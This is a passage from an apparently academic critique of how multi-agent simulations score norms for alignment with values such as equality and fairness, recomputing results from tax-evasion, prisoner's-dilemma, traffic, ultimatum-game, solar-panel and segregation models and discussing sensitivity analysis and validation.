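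| Society under a 30% flat tax | Score at the start | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth uniform from 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Starting Gini index of 0.8 | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0.96 |
| Uniform wealth, plus unequal income | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Uniform wealth, plus unequal income and equal living costs | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The income figures are invented, and different figures would give different scores. But earning and spending are ordinary parts of a model of taxation, and adding them cuts the rise in the score over ten steps from 0.65 to 0.10. The tax still makes a large difference, because without it the unequal incomes would accumulate and the score would fall. A longer horizon hides a mistake about the starting population, which happens only once, but leaving out income has a lasting effect because income arrives at every step.

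### What an evader can expect to pay

Whether the model's 190 honest agents would have a financial reason to keep paying tax depends on how the fine works. Montes and Sierra write that a caught evader owes the evaded tax "plus the additional fraction given by fine", which could be a fraction of the tax or of the evader's wealth. In their earlier paper, they write "the evaded taxes plus some additional percentage", which suggests a fraction of the tax.

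If the fine is a fraction of the tax, an evader's average payment per step, as a share of wealth, is

detection probability × τ × (1 + fine)

An honest agent pays τ, while an evader pays on average τ multiplied by the detection probability times (1 + fine). Evasion is cheaper on average whenever that multiplier is below 1. The model caps the detection probability at one half and the fine at 100%, so the multiplier is at most ½ × 2 = 1. No normative system the search can consider therefore makes evasion cost more on average than paying. The rule that nobody pays more than they own can only reduce what an evader pays.

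In the equality system the product is 0.44 × 1.61, or 0.71, so evaders on average pay 71% of what they owe. An agent who dislikes risk might still prefer to pay, though the model doesn't represent that choice. At a tax rate of 27%, the agent would either lose 27% for certain or take a 44% chance of losing 43%.

On the other reading, a caught evader loses a share of its wealth equal to τ plus the fine, up to everything it owns. The equality system then deters evasion, since even in the most heavily taxed group an evader loses 42% of its wealth on average and an honest agent loses 35%. The other systems deter it only in some groups. The authority catches an evader less than half the time and can take at most all its wealth, so evasion costs less on average than any tax above 50%.

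| System built for | Average payment as a share of tax owed, if the fine is on the tax | Groups in which evasion is cheaper, if the fine is on wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 71% | None |
| Fairness | 70% at most | 4 and 5 |
| Both, by product | 55% at most | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Both, by the lower score | 83% at most | 2, 3 and 5 |

Montes and Sierra's results favour the first reading, in which the fine is on the tax. If the fine were on wealth, in a society with a flat 27% tax and the equality system's detection rate and fine, a caught evader would lose 88% of its wealth. It would then usually need three steps in a row without being caught to overtake the honest agents, and the chance of that is 0.56³, or about 18%. Most evaders would finish at the bottom, and the fairness score would be around +0.6. Montes and Sierra report −0.28, and their plots show most evaders finishing as the richest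 agents. With the fine on the tax, the average evader in the same society ends up about 35% richer than an honest agent, which fits these results much better.

### If everyone evaded

Suppose, then, that the fine is on the tax and all 200 agents decide to evade. The flat tax is still 27%, and the authority still catches each agent 44% of the time. At every step, only those caught pay, losing 43% of their wealth, and everyone shares the proceeds. Because chance decides who pays, the tax creates new inequality as it redistributes. Following the mean and variance of wealth for ten steps gives a standard deviation of about 39% of the mean, which corresponds to a Gini index of roughly 0.21 and an equality score of roughly 0.57.

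With full compliance, the same tax scores 0.97, so the behavioural rule changes the equality score by about 0.4. Even 0.57 is a generous score, because it assumes the tax authority can catch 88 people at every step, up from four or five, at no cost.

Real compliance is likely to fall in between, and it may not change smoothly. *A Game of Tax Evasion* (Di Mauro, Pluchino and Biondo, 2018) simulates citizens who can reconsider whether to pay. Their decisions can depend on how strong their ethical commitment is, how satisfied they are with the public good that taxes fund, and what they think their neighbours believe. The simulations showed thresholds in the mix of taxpayers and evaders. A model with a fixed number of evaders cannot have such thresholds, so its designer would get no warning that a proposed tax might push the society across one.

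### An acceptable system, not the best one

The search for a single value stops as soon as a normative system scores above 0.9. Montes and Sierra recommend this to shorten the search, since scores cannot exceed 1. This is sensible, but it means the reported rates for equality and fairness are not necessarily the best, because the search did not compare them with other sets that score above 0.9.

In the stripped-down society, every flat tax from 17% to 100% scores above 0.9 for equality after ten steps, so a designer can't infer from the reported rates that the fourth group should pay 35% and the richest group only 27%. The choice of tax matters more once agents have incomes. With the unequal income described above and no living costs, a 17% tax scores 0.65 and a 30% tax 0.80, whereas both pass the threshold without income.

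In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023), Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani searched an adapted version of the tax model for norms that promote several values at once. One of their solutions scores 0.93 for equality with tax rates between 2% and 36%. Another scores 0.86 with rates between 52% and 78%, although it taxes the poorest group most heavily. An earlier version of the study reported equality scores above 0.999.

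These scores are not directly comparable with Montes and Sierra's. Riad and colleagues' stated rules cap the probability of catching an evader at one half, but their two solutions use probabilities of 92% and almost 100%. The shares of the fund add up to more than 250%, and the number of evaders is random. Still, the results agree with the arithmetic, which shows that very different taxes can produce a nearly equal society if most agents pay and the money comes back fairly evenly.

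The threshold did not stop the search for both values combined, which ended with a score of 0.66, so the search must have run until it reached one of the limits on the number of rounds. The score is therefore the best that a longer search could find, but it is not a proven maximum.

### Does fairness bring equality with it?

Montes and Sierra conclude that pursuing equality harms fairness, since the equality system scores −0.28 on fairness, and that pursuing fairness is reasonably compatible with equality, since the fairness system scores 0.60 on equality. Sierra (2025) repeated this conclusion in a conference keynote, *Machines that now what matters*, presenting the tax model as a worked example and saying that promoting fairness indirectly leads to equality "but not the other way around".

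The scores with no norms in force, −0.59 for fairness and 0.34 for equality, change the picture.

| System built for | Gain in equality over no norms | Gain in fairness over no norms |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Fairness | 0.26 | 1.52 |

The equality system makes the society fairer by the model's own measure. Its fairness score of −0.28 means that 36% of evaders finish in the poorest group, up from about 20% at the start. This gain in fairness, 0.31, is slightly larger than the fairness system's gain in equality, 0.26. The side effects are still unequal when compared with what the system specialised for each value achieves. The fairness system achieves 43% of the equality system's gain in equality, while the equality system achieves 20% of the fairness system's gain in fairness. But both systems improve both values, so the claim that the benefit runs only one way is wrong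 even within the model.

The score is negative because of where the value measure's zero is set. A society scores 0 on fairness when half the evaders are in the poorest fifth, already far more than would be expected by chance. Riad and colleagues list the equality system's fairness as 0 in their comparison, which hides both the score's size and its sign.

### The authors' defence

Montes and Sierra offered these numbers to illustrate their method, not as advice to a government, and they expect the best normative system to depend on who makes up the society. The calculation with 200 evaders supports this expectation, since the same tax's alignment score falls from 0.97 to about 0.57 when only behaviour changes.

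This is a fair defence of the method. The definition of the alignment score doesn't require obedient agents or a society without wages, and a designer could add disobedience and wages and run the search again. However, adding a single regulation means repeating the search from scratch, which Montes (2023) names as a major limitation in the doctoral thesis *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*. A new behavioural rule also requires a new search, because it changes the score of every candidate.

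The defence does not cover general lessons drawn from the example, such as the one about fairness and equality in Sierra's keynote. Those lessons depend as much on the ten evaders, the missing incomes and the zero point of each scale as on the tax rates.

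## Experiments that change the simulated agents

The calculation with 200 evaders changed the agents in the tax model but not the norms. Sierra and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a much smaller society, the two players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The three norms are no tax on winnings, an incremental tax that takes a larger share of larger winnings, and a flat tax of one third.

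| Outcome of the round | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 3 each | 4 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | 0 and 9 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 6 |
| Both defect | 3 each | 3 each | 2 each |

The score takes the point of view of one player, A, who values equality. People mean different things by that word, so Sierra and colleagues wrote four formulas for it:

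- On the strict reading, A prefers any round that narrows the gap between the two players' total winnings, as a share of the larger total.
- On two moderate readings, A wants both equality and personal gain. The two formulas combine these wishes differently.
- On the self-interested reading, A looks only at A's own winnings and ignores the other player, B.

A player either makes the same move in every round or picks one of the two moves at random. For each combination of these strategies, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds and reported how the three taxes ranked.

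| Behaviour | Strict reading | Moderate readings | Self-interested reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always cooperates, B random | Incremental first | Tie | No tax, then flat, then incremental |
| A always defects, B random | Incremental first | Tie | Misprinted |
| A random, B always cooperates | Incremental first | Tie | Tie |
| A random, B always defects | Incremental first | Incremental first | No tax and incremental tie, flat last |
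| Both random | Tie | Tie | Tie |

Under the strict reading, the incremental tax ranks first in four of the five settings, and no other tax ranks above it in any of them. Under the moderate readings, the taxes score differently only when B always defects. For a self-interested A, the order depends on who cooperates. The incremental tax ranks last when A always cooperates, but it ties with having no tax when B always defects, because A then never wins more than 3 and the incremental tax takes nothing from winnings of 3 or less.

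### Recomputing the rankings

If both players start with nothing, the game is small enough to check by hand, and several of the reported rankings do not follow from the printed formulas.

The flat tax multiplies all winnings by two thirds. All four formulas use only ratios of winnings, so the flat tax must score the same as no tax in every setting. In the table, the two scores differ in two places, both in the self-interested column.

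The self-interested reading gives all three taxes the same average grade. Its grade for a round is A's winnings in that round as a share of A's total so far. If each round is a fresh random draw, the latest of t rounds contributes 1/t of the total on average, like every other round. The grade is 0 while A has won nothing, but this is equally likely under all three taxes. A tax changes the amounts won but not these averages. The second moderate reading is half the difference between two such shares, one for each player, so the taxes should tie under it too, even when B always defects.

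A positive starting balance would explain why an A who always cooperates prefers no tax. It would also put no tax above the flat tax when B always cooperates, but the table has a tie there. The reversals in the self-interested column are therefore weak evidence that behaviour changes rankings.

The strict reading is easier to calculate because the changes in the gap from round to round cancel. The score is minus the average final gap, divided by the ten rounds. It doesn't matter which of the two players is random, so the five settings reduce to three.

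| Behaviour | No tax or flat tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|
| One always cooperates, the other random | −0.059 | −0.056 |
| One always defects, the other random | −0.073 | −0.056 |
| Both random | −0.028 | −0.023 |

No score is above zero, because the players start equal and cannot become more equal. The lead of 0.003 in the first row is small but well above the sampling error, which is below 0.0002 with 20,000 games. In the last row the incremental tax leads by more than that, although the paper reports a tie. Sierra and colleagues attribute the tie to random play, which they say leads to an egalitarian society. Random play treats the players alike, but luck still leaves the loser about 28% behind the winner after ten untaxed rounds.

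The incremental tax's first place is more secure than the paper suggests. Under this tax, the winner of an unequal round gets a third more than either player gets in an equal round. Without a tax, the winner gets 1.5 times as much as for mutual cooperation and three times as much as for mutual defection. Unequal rounds therefore count for less under the incremental tax, and the final gap is never larger than without a tax, whatever sequence of moves the players make.

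The scores are much less stable than this ranking. Without a tax, the score falls by 0.045, from −0.028 to −0.073, when one of two random players switches to constant defection. Changing the tax while behaviour stays the same never changes the score by more than 0.017. A society with the best tax and one constant defector scores lower than an untaxed society of random players.

### What equal likelihood leaves out

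Sierra and colleagues give every transition the same weight and leave the effect of this assumption to future work. In the game, this means a player who is free to choose cooperates half the time under every tax. In the strict ranking, the incremental tax comes first at any rate of cooperation, so the choice of one half doesn't affect the result. The ranking does depend on the rate being the same under each tax.

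That is doubtful, because the taxes change the payoff for cooperating. Without a tax, two players who both cooperate earn twice as much as two who both defect. Under the incremental tax they earn 3 either way, so the pair has nothing to gain from learning to cooperate. Suppose that untaxed players learn to cooperate in every round, while players under the incremental tax keep moving at random. The untaxed pair stays equal and scores 0, the taxed pair scores −0.023, and the ranking reverses. Even if the untaxed players each cooperate only three times in four, they score about −0.022, slightly better than the taxed pair.

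This is an example of the Lucas critique in a game with two moves, although the payoffs alone do not show whether real players would respond this way.

### Players who choose their strategies

In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2020) let the players choose how to play the same game, but without taxes. Each player has a value, either equality or personal gain, and a strategy for the whole game. The pair is in alignment equilibrium when neither player can raise the alignment with their own value by switching strategy while the other keeps theirs. The idea adapts the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which no player can earn more by switching alone.

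Montes and Sierra score equality after each round using the Gini index, rescaled so that equal wealth gets +1 and one player owning everything gets −1. They score personal gain as −1, −⅓, ⅓ or +1 when a player wins 0, 3, 6 or 9 in a round. They estimate each alignment score from 10,000 ten-round games.

In the first experiment, a strategy is a fixed probability of cooperating. If either player values personal gain, the only equilibrium is that both always defect, because a player who values gain defects whatever the other does, and a player who values equality does the same in response. If both players value equality, Montes and Sierra find an equilibrium wherever the two probabilities match, so there are infinitely many.

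Matching the other player's cooperation rate is only roughly the best reply, though. Against someone who cooperates 70% of the time, a single round ends unequally in 42% of cases if the player also cooperates 70% of the time, but in only 30% if the player always cooperates. Over ten rounds, the advantage of cooperating more than the other player shrinks but doesn't disappear. Montes and Sierra plotted ten probabilities for each player, which is probably too few to show it.

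In the second experiment, A reacts to the previous round and B still cooperates with a fixed probability. A can choose tit-for-tat, which copies B's last move, a rule that mostly cooperates, or a rule that mostly defects. A's value alone now determines the outcome. If A values equality, B ends up always cooperating, even when B cares only about personal gain, because tit-for-tat rewards cooperation. If A values personal gain, B always defects, even when B cares only about equality.

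The rules of the game stay the same, but the players earn 6 per round in one equilibrium and 3 in the other. This difference would clearly change a prosperity score but hardly affect an equality score, since the players end up as rich as each other whether they always cooperate or always defect. The value the designer measures therefore partly determines how much a norm's score depends on behaviour.

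Montes and Sierra left the effect of norms on these equilibria to later work, but the payoffs give part of the answer for the three taxes of the earlier experiment. Under each tax, a player still earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two players who value only gain and choose fixed probabilities would therefore always defect. They would stay equal, and the taxes would tie on the strict reading. The incremental tax would lose the lead it has with random players.

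### Groups with different values

Riad and colleagues, who searched the adapted tax model for norms that serve several values at once, describe their citizens as heterogeneous. Each wealth group has its own aim:

- The poorest group wants a low tax rate for itself.
- The second group has no aim.
- The third wants fairness, in the sense of poor evaders.
- The fourth wants a large share of the money that the government hands back.
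- The richest wants a large share of all wealth.

The government wants equality. The search treats the five aims as separate objectives and returns many compromises, from which a decision-maker has to choose.

| Aim that the chosen norms serve best | Equality score |
|---|---|
| Equality (government) | 1.00 |
| Fairness (third group) | 0.76 |
| Low tax rate (poorest group) | −0.23 |
| Share of redistributed money (fourth group) | −0.49 |
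| Share of all wealth (richest group) | −0.60 |

In the last row, the richest fifth of the population holds 99.9% of the wealth. If that fifth held all of it, split equally among its members, the Gini index would be 0.8 and the equality score would be −0.60, so the figures are consistent.

The very wide range comes from the norms, which differ from row to row. The citizens' aims affect only the search, not what the citizens do. Members of the richest group want to be richer, but they don't hide income or work more, and evaders evade whatever their group values. The study therefore shows how much depends on whose values a designer serves, but not how a norm's score changes when people act on their values, as the players in the alignment equilibrium do.

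### Agents who weigh the risk of a penalty

Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2016), in *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes*, add norms to a Markov decision process. Each norm has a penalty and a probability that the enforcer detects a violation. A norm-compliant agent looks for the best plan within the rules, while a self-interested agent breaks a rule if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Comparing the two shows how much an agent gives up by obeying the norms. In their experiments, they varied the penalties and the probability of detection.

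In *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi simulate a traffic system of self-interested agents. The agents travel along lanes between randomly assigned gateways. They know their own position but cannot see one another, so they risk getting in each other's way. Eight norms each prescribe the direction of travel in one lane. When the enforcer detects an agent going the wrong way, it turns the agent round and collects a penalty. The enforcer pays for each sanction it carries out and for monitoring, which costs more when detection is more likely.

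In simulations with ten agents and a million time steps, the enforcer profited most when it detected 3% of violations. Fagundes and colleagues warn that with enforcement this weak, so many agents may travel the wrong way that the norms no longer coordinate them. An authority that judged its norms by revenue could therefore choose a detection rate too low for the norms to work.

The tax model cannot produce this conflict because detection is free in it and evaders never change their behavior in response to it. Fagundes and colleagues' agents know the detection rate and adjust to it.

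### Drivers who can abandon a rule

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, go further and let agents exchange one norm for another. The agents are simulated cars driving through a junction of two roads on a 7 by 7 grid. When two cars collide, the program records the situation and writes several rules for it, such as "never give way", "give way to the right" and "give way always". It then gives different rules to different cars. Each car obeys the rule it holds, but rules with above-average payoffs spread through the population, as successful strategies do in evolutionary game theory.

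When two cars meet, one on the left and one on the right, each scores 0 if it collides, 0.7 if it stops safely and 1 if it drives on safely. If half the cars never give way and half give way to the right, a car that never gives way scores above 0 only when it comes from the right and meets a car that gives way. Morales and colleagues calculate a fitness of 0.25 for never giving way and 0.6 for giving way to the right. The average fitness is 0.425, so the share of cars that never give way falls from 50% to about 41%, and the share that give way to the right rises to about 59%.

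A set of norms is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly every car follows it, no car can do better with a different rule. Morales and colleagues tested one such set in 100 simulations by continually adding cars that followed other rules, and the original set always prevailed in the end. This test gives designers useful information that an alignment score alone does not, because a norm that scores well among obedient agents may not last among agents that can drop it.

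In 1,000 simulations, the cars always settled on a rule that avoided collisions where two cars met. When only one car needed to stop, they settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51%. The two rules are equally good, so the choice between them was random.

Morales and colleagues then changed the drivers by varying their reward for stopping from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They kept the reward for colliding at 0 and the reward for driving on without colliding at 1. A higher reward for stopping means that drivers mind waiting less or fear collisions more, so they accept less risk. Driving on with a collision risk of q earns 1 − q on average, so a driver whose reward for stopping is 0.7 prefers to drive on at any risk below 30%.

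| Reward for stopping | Collision risk a driver accepts to avoid waiting | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any risk short of certainty | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Up to 90% (at 0.1) or 70% (at 0.3) | Up to 80% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Up to 30% (at 0.7) or 20% (at 0.8) | Up to 93% |
| 1 | None | 100% |

Every row has the same junction and the same set of rules that the program can write. Only the drivers' preferences differ, yet the share of collisions avoided ranges from 0% to 100%. In the last row, every car gives way to every other car and traffic stops permanently. A value measure that counted only collisions would give this outcome the highest score.

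The method also cannot find a rule that protects people from drivers who don't mind colliding, because drivers adopt only norms that suit them. Morales and colleagues pointed out this limit and planned to add penalties to address it.

The simulation gives no reason to prefer one of these populations over another. The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma, where players can be random, reactive or selfish, and no experiment compares them with people. Such studies can show that a score or a ranking depends on the agents, but choosing between the agents requires evidence from outside the model.

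We know from everyday experience that hardly any driver at a junction would accept a one-in-five chance of a crash to save a moment's wait, so even the drivers whom Morales and colleagues call highly averse to colliding are far more reckless than real ones. A realistic reward for stopping would be just below 1, but the experiment tests no value between 0.9, where drivers still accept a 10% risk of a crash, and 1, where nobody moves.

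## Rival behavioural rules tested against the same human data

One way to choose between simulated agents is to run each candidate rule on a task that people have already done and drop the rules whose results don't match theirs. Often several rules match, and they may give different results for a norm that the people in the data never faced.

### Two rules with the same past

Different mechanisms can produce the same observed outcome, a problem modellers call equifinality. Suppose 200 people live under a 20% wealth tax and ten of them evade it. Including fines, the average evader pays 75% of the tax they owe, so evasion saves them 5% of their wealth.

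Two rules reproduce this record exactly. Under a fixed rule, the same ten agents always evade, as in Montes and Sierra's tax model. Under a flexible rule, each agent evades if the saving exceeds its reluctance to cheat, which is spread evenly across agents from 0 to 100% of wealth. A saving of 5% then leads 5% of the agents to evade, which is again ten.

| Norm | Saving from evasion | Evaders, fixed rule | Evaders, flexible rule |
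|---|---|---|---|
| 20% tax, evaders pay 75% of what they owe | 5% | 10 | 10 |
| 40% tax, evaders pay 75% | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 60% tax, evaders pay 50% | 30% | 10 | 60 |

Both rules give ten evaders every year under the 20% tax, so more years of that data would not tell them apart, but a single year under a different tax would.

### Values and conventions in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer demands part of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared four kinds of simulated population with 5,950 human demands and replies from five earlier studies:

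- Learners care only about money and tend to repeat choices that have paid off.
- Value-driven agents weigh wealth against fairness. The weights differ between agents but never change.
- Convention followers do what they think the other side expects. A responder accepts demands up to the average it has seen so far. A proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted.
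- Mixed populations contain both value-driven agents and convention followers.

Mercuur and colleagues call the expectations in the third rule norms, but no authority imposes them.

They first looked at how people play their opening round. The simulated agents played practice rounds until their behaviour settled, to represent the experience people bring to the laboratory.

| Players | Average demand out of 1,000 | Demands accepted |
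|---|---|---|
| People (95% confidence interval) | 562 (547 to 576) | 81% (76% to 85%) |
| Learners, best setting | 551 | 60% |
| Value-driven agents, best setting | 561 | 82% |
| Convention followers, random start | 494 | 50% |

The data rule out populations of only convention followers, as well as the learners, which never matched both averages. But a mixed population with a few convention followers fits as well as a purely value-driven one, so the opening round does not distinguish the two.

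The value-driven agents' fit is also less impressive than it looks, because Mercuur and colleagues tuned the model's two adjustable numbers, the mean and the spread of the weights, to match two averages. They did not tune the model to match the standard deviation of the demands, so that is a better test. It was 104 for the agents and 129 for people.

Over ten rounds, people gradually demand a little more, and their acceptance rate dips and then recovers. Value-driven agents never change their behaviour. Convention followers match the human demands in almost every round, but after the first round they reject about half of all demands. When about ten of the 32 players are convention followers, most of the simulated averages fall within the human range, though no mixture reproduces the whole pattern.

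This difference would matter to someone designing a norm that caps demands at 500 for five rounds and then lapses. Value-driven proposers would immediately go back to their old demands. Responders who follow convention would still count the low demands in their averages, so they would reject some demands they would otherwise have accepted. The cap would have a lasting effect in a mixed population but not in a value-driven one, although both populations fit the human data from the opening round.

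### Sharing water

Games with more players have not clearly shown which rule best fits the human data either. In an irrigation game, five people decide in each of ten rounds how much to invest in shared infrastructure and how much water to take. Players upstream have better access to the water, but the system needs everyone's contributions. *Effect of communication in irrigation games*, a published description of the simulation, compares simple baselines (selfish, cooperative and random agents) with agents that cooperate if others do and agents that hold social values.

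Janssen and Baggio tested behavioural theories on data from 44 groups and found that none clearly outperformed the others (*Using Agent-Based Models to Compare Behavioral Theories on Experimental Data*, 2017). In an earlier comparison, they found that a simple mix of random, selfish and altruistic agents did not do much worse than the best models (Baggio and Janssen, *Comparing agent-based models on experimental data of irrigation games*, 2013).

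Two behavioural rules can fit the data almost equally well but predict very different effects for a norm. Suppose upstream players take 6 units of water on average. Half might take 10 and half 2, or all might take 6. A quota of 6 would cut the average to 4 in the first population and change nothing in the second. Records of individual decisions would distinguish these two populations, so a modeller who has such records shouldn't fit only the averages.

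### One psychological theory, three programs

Modellers can derive different behavioural rules from the same theory, because they still have to turn it into code. According to the theory of planned behaviour, which is popular with modellers, people act on intentions. These depend on their attitudes, social pressure and how much control they think they have.

Muelder and Filatova (2018), in *One Theory*, coded this theory in three ways to simulate whether 5,800 homeowners in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen would install solar panels. All three versions used the same local data and the same four considerations: payback time, carbon savings, neighbours with panels, and comfort. They differed mainly in how income enters the decision:

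- In version A, a household must first pass a random affordability test, which richer households pass more often. It then installs panels if it prefers them to its current situation.
- In version B, there is no separate test, and income is one more consideration to weigh.
- In version C, the test compares the household's income with the payback on the panels. A household that passes installs them if their overall appeal exceeds a fixed level.

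After 30 half-year steps, 91% of households had panels in version A, 75% in version B and 58% in version C. These are averages over 50 runs, and the runs of each version differed very little.

The versions also lead to different conclusions about policy. In these runs, every household knows what the panels will earn, but Muelder and Filatova then let about 55% of households misjudge the payback. If a designer scores the society as twice the share of households with panels, minus 1, we can calculate the relative alignment of a norm that guarantees accurate information.

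| Version | Uptake with accurate information | Uptake with misjudged payback | Relative alignment of accurate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0% | 90.7% | +0.01 |
| B | 74.8% | 77.4% | −0.05 |
| C | 57.6% | 98.2% | −0.81 |

A designer using version A would think the norm made almost no difference, while one using version C would think it was a disaster.

Version C's result probably comes from the way the rule is written. Misinformed households draw a new error at every step, so they get many chances to pass the income test. As printed, the test is also oddly easier to pass when the payback is worse, because a household passes when its income score is higher than the panels' payback score. This would explain why uptake in version C rose to 81% in one set of runs when households had to bear the cost of searching for information.

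Muelder and Filatova did not try to establish which version is correct. *Formalizing the Theory of Planned Behavior in Agent-Based Models, Literature review* (2024) found that modellers still turn the theory into code in different ways, depending on their research questions and data.

### The segregated city

In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a simulated city can become far more segregated than any of its residents want. His agents try to move only when fewer than half of their neighbours belong to their own group. They treat a neighbourhood where their group's share is 50% the same as one where it is 90%.

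In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, Bruch and Mare (2006) tested whether the result depends on this sharp threshold. Their city had 250,000 homes, 15% of them empty, and equal numbers of black and white agents. They compared Schelling's rule with a continuous one, in which a neighbourhood's appeal rises steadily with the share of own-group neighbours. They measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, which is 0 when every district has the same mix and 1 when no district is mixed. The threshold rule produced high segregation, but under the continuous rule the index levelled off at about 0.1.

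Bruch and Mare then used surveys from Detroit, Los Angeles and Boston, in which people said what mix of neighbours they would accept or prefer. The answers changed gradually with the mix, with no threshold. Simulated agents with these preferences produced little segregation, so they suggested that racial preferences alone may not explain how segregated American cities are.

The simulation results behind this comparison were wrong. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008) rebuilt the model in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* and could not reproduce them. The comparison had looked like an ideal use of human data, because the rival rules seemed to predict different outcomes and the survey answers favour one of them.

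In the model, an agent's probability of choosing a home is proportional to exp(β × F), where F is the appeal of the neighbourhood and β is the strength of the preference relative to chance. At β = 0, agents move at random. At β = 1, an agent with Schelling's threshold and equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable homes to choose from picks an unacceptable one 27% of the time. When β is very large, agents almost never pick an unacceptable home if an acceptable one is available.

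Bruch and Mare reported low segregation under the continuous rule at β = 1 and at every value they tried from 5 to 55. Van de Rijt and colleagues found low segregation only when β was about 1 or less. Raising β from 1 to 55 increased the segregation index by 0.53 under the continuous rule. Switching between the continuous and threshold rules changed the index by 0.11 at β = 1 and by 0.17 at β = 55.

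A city with only two neighbourhoods shows why β matters so much. Let m be the share of one group that lives in the first neighbourhood, with the other group distributed in the opposite way. The city is stable only if

m = exp(βm) / (exp(βm) + exp(β(1 − m)))

For β up to 2, the only solution is m = 0.5, which is full integration. Above 2, integration becomes unstable and two segregated solutions appear. At β = 3, about 93% of each group lives in its own neighbourhood.

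Bruch and Mare (2008), in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, acknowledged an error in their code and accepted that the preferences in the Detroit survey lead to high segregation, but maintained that the shape of the preference matters. In their corrected runs, the threshold rule segregates the city more when β, the strength of preference, is below about 5. Above that, both rules lead to high segregation, and the continuous rule gets there faster. Van de Rijt and colleagues had concluded that strong continuous preferences segregate the city more than strong threshold preferences, but they stopped their simulations after a million steps. In longer runs, the gap between the two rules steadily shrank.

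The correction would have changed the case for a housing policy. Suppose a designer values integration and grades the city by 1 minus twice the index. With an index of 0.1, a city with no housing policy scores 0.8, so no norm can add more than 0.2. In the corrected model at β = 55, the index is a little over 0.6 after a million steps, so the city scores about −0.25 and a norm could add up to about 1.25.

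### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. The earlier example of a taxed society with incomes is small enough to show the main methods. The table gives the society's equality score after ten steps of a 30% flat tax, for two levels of income inequality and two levels of living costs.

| Gini index of incomes | No living costs | Living costs of 10 per step |
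|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The simplest method changes one input at a time. Starting from the top left cell, lowering income inequality raises the score by 0.08, and introducing living costs lowers it by 0.37. This method takes little compute and is easy to read, but it misses interactions between inputs. Changing both inputs together shows that income inequality affects the score almost three times as much when people have living costs.

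Another method divides the variance of the output among the inputs. If the four cases are equally likely, living costs account for 76% of the variance in the score, income inequality for 19%, and the interaction between them for the rest. In larger models, analysts estimate these shares by running the simulation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. The shares depend on the range the analyst allows for each input, so an input can look unimportant because its range was too narrow.

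All these methods vary only the inputs the model already has. The original tax model has no incomes, so no analysis of its inputs could show that incomes matter. Varying its starting inequality barely changes the ten-step score, so the result looks far more robust than it is.

Varying a setting in one version of the solar panel model also doesn't show how different another version's results could be. When Muelder and Filatova varied an important setting in version A, uptake changed by at most 14%. An analyst who had only that version would not have expected the 58% of version C.

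A programming error can also make a model look robust. Bruch and Mare varied β, which was the right test, but the level of segregation hardly changed because their code was faulty.

### Checking the program and the people in it

Modellers distinguish verification, checking whether the program does what its designer intended, from validation, checking whether the model resembles the world. The segregation results failed verification, before human data could be useful. To guard against their own mistakes, van de Rijt and colleagues had different programmers write the model twice, in different languages, and also solved the two-neighbourhood version with algebra. Bruch and Mare later published their corrected code and software for testing it.

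Kammler (2025) argues in *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations* that existing agent designs neglect important parts of how people respond to norms. People pay attention to the parts of a norm that affect them, and they may break it or look for a way round it. Kammler's own agents can do all of this. The thesis simulates a restaurant trade without the norm, with agents that can only obey it, and with agents that can respond in different ways. These scenarios can show whether the agents behave as intended, but data on people are needed to show whether that behaviour is realistic.

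Mercuur and colleagues suggest measuring a model's adjustable parameters separately. Researchers could survey how strongly people hold each value, find out how many act on convention, and interview players about their choices. The modeller would then have fewer parameters to tune, so a good fit would be more convincing. Muelder and Filatova recommend checking each part of a psychological theory against data on individuals before using it in a simulation. They also propose a public library with several implementations of each theory, which would make it easier to test a policy under different versions. Agents trained to copy human play, or built on language models, reduce the need to choose a theory, but they also need to be tested under norms that are new to them.

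### Ranking norms without predicting their effects

A designer may argue that a model doesn't have to predict levels, as long as it ranks norms correctly. This is reasonable when the model's errors affect the norms equally and so cancel out in the comparison.

The defence that errors cancel out fails for the solar panel models. The gap of 33 percentage points between versions A and C would be harmless if all the versions agreed on the effect of accurate information, but they don't. A designer therefore can't rely on a general argument about errors cancelling to judge whether a particular comparison is safe.

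To support the defence, the modeller would need real outcomes under at least two norms and would have to predict their order without tuning the model to those outcomes. Correct predictions for five separate pairs of norms would be much better evidence than one, since guessing would get all five right only once in 32 attempts but a single pair right half the time. The tested norms should also differ as much as the candidates do, because a model that correctly ranks a 20% tax against a 25% tax may still rank either of them wrongly against a 79% tax.

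The irrigation experiments come closest to such a test, because the experimenters imposed two different rules on communication. Groups with limited communication were more unequal at the end than groups with full communication. A model that predicted this order would have ranked one pair of rules correctly.

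## A case with real population data: poverty rules in Barcelona

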